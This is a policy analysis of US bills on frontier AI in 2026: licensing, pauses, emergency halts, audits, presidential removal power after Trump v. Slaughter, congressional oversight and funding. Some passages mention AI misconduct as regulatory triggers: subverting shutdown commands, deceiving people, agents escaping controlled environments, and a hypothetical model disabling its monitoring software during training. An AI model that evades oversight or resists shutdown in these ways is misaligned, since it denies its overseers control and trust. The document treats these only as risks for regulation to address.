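Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts. Work on any system trained with 10^25 operations or more would stop at once, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. They would also have to submit a plan before starting development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

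The threshold is a tenth of the one in President Biden's 2023 order. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the pause would affect far more than the few companies building the most advanced models.

The length of the pause would be hard to predict because federal departments seldom fill every post, and this one would first need money from Congress and a secretary confirmed by the Senate. A president who opposed the pause would have a reason to fill the posts quickly, but senators who supported it could hold up the nominee. A fixed end date would keep such delays from extending the pause, but the pause might then end before the rules were in place.

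The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a reprint of the sponsors' press release, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also includes AI that could "match" people across a broad range of tasks, which would outlaw AGI. The press release's wording is closer to Stan's account of the bill text, in which the ban covers systems that beat human performance. Under that wording, a company could apply to build AGI, but a model that equalled people at everything would become illegal if it improved slightly.

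Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to deceive people, to modify the system's own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Read literally, the capacity to deceive is an extremely broad criterion, because any chatbot that can write a detective story can also write a convincing lie. The department would have to define deception much more narrowly or forbid most of the models now on sale.

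People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. The sponsors list only protective duties for the department, so it would avoid the dual mandate that caused problems for the Atomic Energy Commission.

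A researcher on OpenAI's safety staff and a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for stronger safeguards, praised the sponsors but wanted a "more measured approach".

### Power to order a halt

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is closer to that description. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists two more sponsors from each party. The bill places companies in three tiers, and those in higher tiers also take on the duties of the tiers below. Dollar amounts cover the previous three years.

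| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; register and pay a fee |
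| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed auditor to judge whether the safeguards are good enough |

A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, would write the rules, receive the incident reports and license the auditors. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the bill creates the position in one line of its definitions. The official would have 180 days to issue three sets of regulations, including minimum standards for safety frameworks, and would probably still be hiring staff during that time.

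The licensed auditors, which the bill calls independent verification organisations, would have access to a company's unredacted records, systems and staff. They would report at least every six months and recommend corrections. The company would have 14 days to describe its response, and the auditor would have another seven to say whether it was adequate. Companies would have a year to hire an auditor after the under secretary first licensed one that could take the work, so the first audits would come late.

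Auditors would judge a company by whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Under this unusual safety standard, a company that expected its model to cure several diseases could justify a much larger danger than one that expected to sell advertising, even if the models were identical. The auditors would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless someone could prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Immunity may be necessary to persuade anyone to take the job, but it leaves the loss of a licence as the main penalty for careless work.

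Only the commerce secretary could order a company to stop, and only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending danger that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to cause the harm by helping someone make a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. A gradual loss of human influence over institutions would not qualify, because it would not be a single incident.

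The secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the danger. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too imminent. The order would last up to 45 days. If the company asked for a hearing within ten days, the secretary would have to justify the order and rule within 30 days, so the same official would issue the order and decide whether it was right. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only on new findings. Courts could not review the provisional order until there was a final one, except to hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. A company that defied an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully defied one could be imprisoned for up to ten years.

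These powers would cover internal work as well as released products. OpenAI would probably have had to report the July break-in at Hugging Face as a loss of control, but the secretary could have halted the work only after finding that it threatened far greater damage than the break-in caused.

The bill would also bar any federal official, including the president, from limiting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. If this had been the law in June, the Commerce Department could not have used export controls against Anthropic's models for that reason. It might have given another reason, such as keeping the models away from foreign users, and left a court to decide whether to believe it.

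### The fight over state laws

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want one national standard to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing rules that put "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets of this ban. States could still protect children, apply general laws to AI companies and regulate the businesses that use AI.

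The word "new" could lead to a lawsuit. California could argue that a duty already in force when Congress passed the act was not new, and a company could respond that this reading would leave the ban on enforcing such rules with very little effect. The dispute matters because states have moved faster than Congress. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California officials to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies.

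In November Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues write that the new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. The federal rules would then be a minimum, which would remove much of what a company might hope to gain from the bill. Trahan would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The original bill tells auditors to examine the risks of internal use but does not single out recursive self-improvement.

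Democrats will have the House majority needed to pass Trahan's version without Obernolte, but they could not override a veto on their own. Some Republicans may be persuadable. In September a bipartisan group of ten House members asked their leaders to speed up the pending AI oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Leadership Now Project, an association of business leaders, has since called for giving the government authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

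### Compulsory testing at the Energy Department

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The Senate sent it to the commerce committee, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* showed no further action by June 2026.

The energy secretary would have 90 days to set up a programme to test systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to supply details of a system's training and design, and could not deploy it unless they complied, according to the text on Congress.wiki. The fine would be at least $1 million a day. The FRONTIER Act would let a court fine a company up to $1 million a day for breaking the reporting and audit rules.

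Congress Docket lists the incidents that concern the sponsors, including loss of control, scheming by an AI system, threats to critical infrastructure, and significant erosion of civil liberties or markets. The last of these goes far beyond the FRONTIER Act's single catastrophic incident. But to comply, a developer would only have to take part in the tests and hand over information. It would not have to pass, so a company whose model performed alarmingly could still release it unless Congress or another agency acted on the results.

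The programme would also have to propose ways for the government to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, which under the bill could include nationalisation. Congress would have to enact any such proposal. The Energy Department has the laboratories and the experience with classified work to run the tests, but it would be testing AI companies that it depends on for the Genesis Mission.

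### One training run under four sets of rules

Suppose a company has earned $8 billion and spent $15 billion on AI over the past three years. It has trained frontier models before and now plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations. For the table, also suppose that each bill has become law and its rules are in force.

| Law | Who must know before training starts | Who can stop the training | On what ground |
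|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, during the pause | No one can approve the run | The law already forbids it | The run is above 10^25 operations |
| The same act, after the pause | The new department, through a charter and a development plan | The department | The company lacks a charter, breaks the rules or builds a banned system |
| FRONTIER Act | The under secretary, through a yearly registration | The commerce secretary; a court, if the company has not registered | Imminent catastrophic risk; failure to register |
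| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department, if it asks | No one; the bill blocks deployment | The company has not taken part in testing |
| Present federal law | No one | No one, under any rule written for AI | None |

To register under the FRONTIER Act, a company would list its addresses, main owners and contacts, but would not have to describe the training run. Officials would learn more from the auditor and from the company's quarterly summaries of risks from internal use.

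Suppose that halfway through training, the model repeatedly disables the software that monitors it. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the department could treat this as a banned characteristic or a breach of the approved plan. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would have 72 hours to report the behaviour if it amounted to a loss of control. Deception during a test designed to provoke it would not by itself be a reportable incident. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could order a halt that day. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Department examine the model, but training could continue.

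The company's lawyers would have a better defence if the trouble began before the run was a third complete. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and this run would pass that mark only at that point. The bill's definition of a developer includes a company that has only started training, which suggests that its sponsors meant to cover unfinished models. They could make this clear by adding a few words. They could also close a gap for newcomers, who would have 90 days to register after first qualifying as a large developer, by which time a first run might be nearly over.

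Under current law, a company could train an AI model without telling the federal government. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 only invites companies to show officials a model before release. The order rules out mandatory licensing under its own terms, but Congress could still require a licence. California law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to get approval for a training run.

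Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would cover a smaller company that planned a run of 5 × 10^25 operations. The Sanders–Casar bill would stop the run during the pause and require a charter afterwards.

### China, thresholds and expertise

The main objection to the Sanders–Casar pause is that China would keep developing AI. Trump told the United Nations the week the bill was introduced that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry sets its own limits according to its tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulation, but it does not address foreign competition.

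Sanders answered more directly that the United States and China would have to cooperate, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did on nuclear weapons. His bill would require the new department and the State Department to seek an agreement. But in the 1987 treaty both sides agreed to destroy missiles, and the United States did not disarm first. The comparison therefore supports a pause that depends on China taking part better than one that starts immediately. Starting alone could still show that the United States was serious, but it would give up something the country might have traded. This objection applies less to the FRONTIER Act, because an emergency order would stop one company's dangerous work while other American developers continued.

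As developers learn to get more capability from the same computing power, a dangerous model may fall below a computing threshold that would once have covered it. The FRONTIER Act directs the under secretary to consider more efficient algorithms when reviewing its threshold, but lets the official only raise it. If models became dangerous at 5 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. The bill counts later fine-tuning towards the total, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by splitting a run into stages. But a company could train a small model on the answers of a large one, and the large model's computing power would apparently not count.

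The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the energy secretary propose a different definition, which Congress would have to approve. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence by what it can do, so their permanent ban would not become outdated in the same way. But officials would have to measure a system's capabilities before it was powerful enough to demonstrate them in the real world.

All three bills would also need people who understand frontier models, most of whom work or have worked for the companies. The FRONTIER Act includes conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, on whether the private auditors were independent. But each auditor would propose its own tests when applying for a licence, so the under secretary would need enough expertise to recognise a bad proposal. For expertise, Sanders and Casar's bill relies on scientific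 advisers, and Hawley and Blumenthal's on the Energy Department. The FRONTIER Act also gives auditors compulsory access to company records, which would make it harder for companies to hide information, but officials would still have to understand what was found.

None of the bills would let the government choose what a company builds. The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close in an emergency, because the secretary could allow work to continue only with specified safeguards and describe the changes that would end an order. The Sanders–Casar department could reject a plan or require a company to remove a capability. Only the Hawley–Blumenthal bill opens a route to government ownership, which would require a further act of Congress. Casar told reporters he was excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs", but his proposed department could only approve a medical system that a company had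 already decided to develop.

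## Party balance, independence and control by Congress

The three bills give their strongest powers to a cabinet secretary, whom the president can dismiss at any time. Supporters of a commission hope to avoid this by dividing decisions among several members from both parties. But in June 2026 the Supreme Court made it much easier for a president to dismiss commission members too, so a design that looked safe in 2025 may no longer work.

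### Three meanings of "bipartisan"

People call a body bipartisan when both parties have seats on it, when both parties voted to create it, or when both accept its decisions after power changes hands. Acceptance is the hardest of these to achieve, and it matters most to an AI company planning a data centre it will use under two or three presidents.

A party-balance rule does not guarantee a body's independence, and a body can survive a change of president without one. Trump revived the National Space Council, which has never had such a rule, and President Biden kept it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has had one for more than a century, but Trump dismissed both of its Democrats in March 2025. Ted Lieu's National AI Commission bill had sponsors from both parties and would have split the commission's seats evenly between them. It never became law, so it is unknown whether a new president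 would have respected the commission's work.

### How Congress protects a commission

Congress has five main devices for keeping a commission out of the hands of one party, one president or one industry:

- A party-balance rule limits how many members may come from one party. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, notes that the FTC's law allows no more than three. The rule sets a maximum for one party but no minimum for the other, so a president can leave the remaining seats empty or give them to independents who agree with him.
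- Staggered terms end in different years, so a new president has to wait for seats to open.
- Removal protection limits the grounds for dismissal, usually to inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office.
- Senate confirmation gives senators a veto over each nominee, though not over what the nominee does afterwards.
- Conflict-of-interest rules make members sell shares in the companies they regulate and limit the jobs they can take when they leave.

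Conflict-of-interest rules would be unusually hard to apply to AI. Many people who understand frontier models own shares in private companies and may not be able to sell them quickly. A strict rule would therefore exclude some of the best candidates, while a loose one would let commissioners vote on training runs that could greatly increase the value of their shares.

Fixed terms and party limits depend on removal protection. If the president can dismiss any member, he does not have to wait for a term to end, and he can remove the other party's members without exceeding the limit on members from his own.

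### The law on removal

In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the FTC, because they disagreed about policy. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could protect FTC commissioners from dismissal because their work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", not executive. Nine years earlier, in *Myers v. United States*, the Court had ruled that Congress could not require the president to get the Senate's consent before dismissing a postmaster.

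Congress relied on the 1935 ruling to build dozens of commissions. But the FTC also writes binding rules and takes companies to court, which looks much like executive work. From 2010 the Court grew steadily more sceptical of the distinction between the work of such commissions and executive work.

The ABA Journal reported that Trump gave no cause when he dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. Slaughter sued, and lower courts reinstated her because the 1935 ruling was still binding, but the Supreme Court let Trump keep her out of office while it considered the case. Justice Elena Kagan objected to that interim order, saying such dismissals could end the agencies' bipartisanship as well as their independence, according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*.

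On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* 6–3 for the president and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses part of it must answer to him, and that the president cannot hold officials to account unless he can dismiss them.

The ruling itself covers only the FTC's commissioners. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that dozens of other agencies have similar removal protections, which are now "on precarious legal footing". The Court did not fully define executive power, but said an agency uses that power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. This includes writing rules for companies, judging cases against them and suing them in federal court.

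In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, upholding removal protection for its governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". In *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, Bomboy (2026) calls that decision narrow and says it rested on the administration's failure to let the governor, Lisa Cook, argue her case. The Court did not settle whether Congress can still protect judges of specialist courts such as the Tax Court from removal, or how far a president can directly dismiss junior officials appointed by a department head.

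Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented with Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule. The Court relied on the Federal Reserve's history, which a new independent AI commission would lack. That would weaken an argument its supporters might make, that it resembles a central bank because both make technical decisions that a president might be tempted to distort before an election.

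An AI commission that licensed training runs would act against private companies, so Congress probably could not protect its members from dismissal. But Roberts left Congress free to create independent bodies "to assist it with its functions" (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*). Such a commission could study AI and advise Congress without its members risking dismissal by the president, but it could not order a company to stop a training run.

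### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the Atomic Energy Commission's licensing work, has every protection on the list. Its five members serve staggered five-year terms, no more than three may belong to one party, and its governing statute lets the president remove them only for cause. Trump began to reduce its independence more than a year before the Court ruled.

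In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to send their important rules to the White House budget office for review. In May he ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its rules and to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* objects that the NRC also had to consult the Defense and Energy departments about limits on radiation exposure. The institute, which campaigns against the concentration of power in technology companies, argues that both departments want to hurry the process to speed up the adoption of AI. That argument is stronger than its claim that the departments lack relevant experience with exposure limits, which is hard to accept because the Energy Department sets such limits for workers at its own sites.

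In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat whose term on the NRC ran until 2029. Hanson said Trump had given no cause. The dismissal ended the NRC's 3–2 Democratic majority about five months into Trump's term. The remaining members had the same legal duties, but they had seen a colleague dismissed without explanation.

Supporters of presidential control have a serious argument about accountability. Voters cannot remove a commissioner, so if a commission blocks something they want, they should be able to blame somebody they can vote out. The May order also cited as a problem that only two of the reactors authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. This is weaker evidence against the NRC than it seems, because the NRC licensed both reactors in 2012 and the builders then took more than a decade to finish them, far over budget. High costs and slow growth in demand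 had discouraged utilities from ordering others.

Congress had also pressed for speed by passing a law in 2024 that directed the NRC to license reactors more efficiently. The Senate approved it by 88 votes to two. Every future commissioner can learn from that law what Congress wanted, whereas they can learn from a dismissal only what the current president wants.

The case for independence is that safety decisions often have drawbacks now and benefits much later, perhaps under another president. A president who wants more reactors before the next election can gain from a quick approval and will probably have left office before any mistake becomes clear. The same would be true of approving an AI model. But independence does not guarantee caution. The Atomic Energy Commission's members were protected from removal when they licensed the reactor near Detroit against their own safety committee's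 advice.

### A five-seat AI commission through a change of president

Suppose Congress creates a five-member AI commission in 2028. Members serve five-year terms, one of which ends each June, and no party may hold more than three seats. The president, from Party A, appoints three members from her own party and two from Party B. In January 2029 a president from Party B takes office, and the Senate confirms everyone he nominates. A Party B member's term ends in 2029, and Party A members' terms end in 2030 and 2031.

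| Date | With removal protection | Without removal protection |
|---|---|---|
| Late January 2029 | 3 from A, 2 from B | 2 from B, after the president dismisses the others |
| July 2029 | 3 from A, 2 from B | 3 from B |
| July 2030 | 2 from A, 3 from B | 3 from B |
| July 2031 | 2 from A, 3 from B | 3 from B |

With removal protection, the new president waits 17 months for a majority. The wait could range from five months, if the first seat to open belonged to Party A, to 29 months, if the first two belonged to Party B. When another Party A seat opens in 2031, the party limit stops him from appointing a fourth member of his own party, so two members who disagree with him can still question witnesses, see the evidence and publish dissents.

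Without removal protection, a new president can gain a majority on a five-member commission on his first day by removing the other party's members. He can stay within the limit of three members from one party by leaving the other two seats empty. Something similar has happened at the FTC, which carried on with only Republicans after its two Democrats had gone.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still use a quorum rule or a supermajority rule as a replacement. A quorum rule would stop the commission from acting with too few members, and a supermajority rule would require some support from the minority party. If the hypothetical commission needed four votes to approve a training run, the president would have to nominate someone from outside his party and persuade the Senate to confirm them.

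But these rules protect the public only if AI companies need permission to train. Under a licensing law such as the Sanders–Casar bill, a commission without enough members could not approve anything, so a president who wanted faster progress would have a reason to fill the seats. If companies could train unless the commission objected, as they can under the FRONTIER Act until the commerce secretary intervenes, the president could stop the commission from acting by dismissing members. The National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between workers and employers, could not decide cases for most of 2025 because it lacked a quorum after Trump dismissed one of its members.

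A quorum rule can also leave a commission unable to approve a safer model or tighten an outdated threshold. The service warns that such rules may stop an agency from acting quickly, "or at all". An AI law could reduce this risk by letting one member order a short emergency halt while requiring four votes to approve a new run.

Congress would also find it hard to take the power back. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in *Slaughter* that a president would probably veto any law that reduced his control over an agency, so Congress might need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. Congress could avoid this by making the commission's powers expire after, say, five years unless renewed. The president would then need Congress's agreement to keep them, but without a deal, AI companies might suddenly have no regulator.

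### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress can also try to control a powerful commission through its own committees. The strongest committee it has created was the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The 1946 act that set up the Atomic Energy Commission gave the committee nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five from either chamber could belong to the same party. The commission itself had no party-balance rule.

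The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy handled almost every bill on atomic energy in both chambers, whereas joint committees usually study a subject and leave the bills to others. Its members could write a proposal, recommend the same text to the House and the Senate, and then settle any differences between the two versions. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", including about secret work. After 1954 it also had to send the committee certain agreements and wait before they took effect.

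The members became experts. Chet Holifield served from the committee's first year until he left Congress at the end of 1974, a longer tenure than that of any commissioner he questioned. The committee had its own technical staff and could hold secret hearings, so the commission could not easily use classification to withhold information from it. After the dispute over the Detroit reactor, Senator Clinton Anderson, one of the committee's leaders, helped pass the law that made the commission's safety advice public.

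Critics charged, largely fairly, that the committee had become an advocate for the technology it oversaw. Its leaders pressed President Truman to build the hydrogen bomb and later pushed the commission to build more reactors. Two members, Anderson and Melvin Price, gave their names to the 1957 Price–Anderson Act, which limited the industry's liability. Members who had spent 20 years on nuclear energy had staked their reputations on it, much as the commissioners had. Party balance did not correct this, because both parties wanted nuclear power to succeed. A committee of Democrats and Republicans who all wanted to beat China to AGI might have the same bias.

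The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy lost its main purpose when Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, and it soon lost Chet Holifield and other defenders. In January 1977 the House took away its authority over bills and divided the work among several committees whose leaders had long wanted that work. The Senate soon did much the same, and Congress abolished the committee by law that September.

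Congress could not copy all of its methods today. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot overturn an official's decision without passing a law, so a congressional committee on AI could not veto licences. A law could still require an AI commission to report every major decision to a committee and wait 30 days before acting, except in an emergency.

### The plans for an AI committee

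Several Democrats proposed AI committees in the autumn of 2026. Senator Ruben Gallego called for a bipartisan select committee on 9 September, and Senator Ben Ray Luján did the same two weeks later, according to Keith (2026), *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. Luján argued that AI falls under too many committees for any one of them to follow it, and that informal working groups cannot build lasting expertise. He did not specify the committee's members or list its powers in detail.

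Senator John Hickenlooper (2026) took up the idea in a November letter to the two candidates for Democratic leader in the Senate. He called for a select committee with "power and resources" and suggested that Congress consider banning AI systems from improving themselves without human control. He also said the committee would help in "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". Republicans would probably be less willing to join a committee that its sponsor had promoted as a benefit to Democrats.

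One of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen, preferred a joint congressional committee. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* supports a similar body to address the danger of AI systems that automate AI research. But Van Hollen lost to Chuck Schumer on 1 December, and Lau and colleagues write that Schumer has not stated his position.

The senators who would have to give up some of their power to a new AI committee are unenthusiastic. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate Finance Committee, wanted "to see the specifics", and Bernie Sanders, who is expected to chair the health and labour committee, did not endorse the plan, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense". Besides self-interest,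 they have a practical reason for concern, because a new committee would need time to hire staff and learn the subject, and senators who already have bills ready might lose months.

Congress has previously given existing committees seats on a new one. The Senate Intelligence Committee, created in 1976, must include members of four other committees, and the majority party has only one more seat than the minority. It can also send bills to the full Senate, which many select committees cannot. House Democrats used a similar approach for their AI commission. *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission AI and Innovation* (2025), from Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office, lists the senior Democrats on the science committee and the energy and commerce committee as additional co-chairs.

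In November House members also started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already has more than two dozen members. WFTV credits three Democrats with launching it, but Lau and colleagues name a Republican, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, as co-chair with the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer. The members want to help write bills and to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions, using their contacts in companies and intelligence agencies to find out what happened. But a caucus is an informal group and cannot issue subpoenas, so if a company refused to explain an accident, the members would have to ask a committee for help.

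### What the election changed

Democrats gained 45 House seats in November, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). They also took nine Senate seats from Republicans, their biggest midterm gain since 1958, as KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* reports. It is less clear that voters wanted an AI regulator. In a poll cited in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85*, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more people cited corruption, the cost of living, the war with Iran or immigration enforcement. Many were probably thinking of electricity bills rather than the risk of losing control of AGI. House Democrats have announced plans for their first 100 days that concentrate on living costs and investigations of the Trump administration.

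In the House, the new majority can create a select committee by a simple vote, which Trump cannot veto. In the Senate, opponents could delay one with a filibuster, which takes 60 votes to end, so Democrats might need four Republicans. A joint committee would need both chambers, but not necessarily the president's signature. To make federal agencies report to the committee, as the Atomic Energy Commission had to, Congress would need to pass a law, which Trump could veto.

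A committee could make company executives testify and could publish what it learned about their models. This would help officials, who currently depend heavily on what companies choose to tell them. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee, partly because it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do. But a committee could not stop a training run, which would require an agency or a court acting under a law passed by Congress.

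Some Democrats want such an agency. In September Representative Ro Khanna called for one like those that regulate nuclear energy and aircraft, according to the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. The nuclear regulator, the NRC, has five members, while a single administrator runs the Federal Aviation Administration. Before *Slaughter*, this difference would have greatly affected a president's ability to change the agencies' decisions, but a president can now probably dismiss the leaders of either.

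Senate Democrats would have some control over appointments. If every Republican supported one of Trump's nominees to a new AI commission, he would still need six Democrats and the vice president's tie-breaking vote. Democrats could demand nominees with a record in AI safety, but Trump could probably dismiss them the day after the Senate confirmed them. The president who takes office in January 2029 would have the same power over anyone who remained.

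## How such a body would be paid for

Congress may no longer be able to protect an AI commissioner from dismissal, but it still controls the money, and how it provides that money affects who controls the work. An agency funded year by year has to please the committees that write the spending bills. A lender has the most influence before making the loan.

### Appropriations and fees

Most agencies depend on annual appropriations. When Congress is late with a spending bill, it passes a stopgap that keeps their funding at roughly the previous level. Trump signed the current one on 2 September, and it runs to 11 December, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). With some exceptions, the Pentagon may not use this money to start programmes, sign multiyear contracts or raise production rates, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division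 A*. A Pentagon AGI programme would therefore need an exception in law to begin under the stopgap. The wait could be long, because Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes a growing risk of a year-long stopgap.

Congress can avoid a yearly spending deadline by providing money that stays available until the agency has spent it. This helps an agency plan a data centre that takes several years to build, but a later Congress can still take back whatever the agency has not yet committed.

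Congress can also approve spending through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Trump requested $350 billion of defence money for 2027 this way, including $113 billion for industrial capacity, according to Legal 500. Once Democrats take over both chambers in January, he will need their votes to get the money.

A regulator can charge the companies it oversees. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget of roughly $1 billion a year from the industry, although Congress still decides how much it may spend. The authority to charge fees can also lapse. Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* reports that the September stopgap funding law had to extend the Environmental Protection Agency's power to collect fees from chemical companies. Fees also give companies some influence, since an agency that needs their money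 has a reason to keep them in business. Drug companies, for example, negotiate the Food and Drug Administration's review deadlines every five years along with their fees.

### Contracts, loans and shares

A multiyear contract lets an agency commit to several years of purchases while Congress provides the money one year at a time. If Congress stops paying, the agency usually owes a cancellation charge, which makes the programme more expensive to end. Defence law normally allows such a contract only for a product with a stable design and moderate technical risk, which can include a submarine. AGI cannot meet those conditions, so the broad authority the US-China commission requested would have to waive them.

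Agencies can fund research and prototypes through "other transactions", agreements that are exempt from most procurement rules. The agency and the company negotiate who owns the results and what the company must disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic each signed such an agreement with the Pentagon in 2025, worth up to $200 million. Anthropic and the Pentagon later disagreed over what the military could do with Anthropic's models, which their agreement had not settled.

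If the government reimburses a company's costs, it can audit them and change the work as it goes along, whereas a fixed-price contract requires officials to describe what they want at the start. In April 2026 Trump made fixed prices the default across the executive branch. A Pentagon memo in September kept cost reimbursement for research on major systems but called for lighter accounting rules and fewer separate audits, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting, Fixed Pricing*. An AGI programme could probably use this exception, but officials would learn less about the contractor's spending than under the earlier rules.

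An advance purchase, such as the Pfizer vaccine order, lets the government decide what counts as delivery, but only if officials can define what they are buying.

Loans and loan guarantees let a small appropriation support a larger investment. Since 1990, agencies have had to budget for the loss they expect on a loan rather than its full amount. If officials expect to lose 10%, Congress can support $10 billion of lending with $1 billion. The lender can attach conditions, but they seldom apply beyond the project. In 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft had agreed to buy the reactor's power, but the loan gave the department no control over which AI models Microsoft trains.

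Buying shares does not necessarily bring control either. In August 2025 the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of it from grants Intel was already due to receive. It accepted no board seat and promised to vote with the directors on most matters. Two months earlier it had gained more control over US Steel without paying anything. It had the legal power to block the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel, and allowed the sale on condition that it receive a "golden share", which lets the president veto plant closures and a move of the headquarters.

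### What a DX rating does

The government can also have its orders filled first under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has lately renewed for months at a time. In December 2025 it moved the act's expiry from January to September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft of the stopgap (2026) included another extension of the act, alongside other extensions that ran to 11 December.

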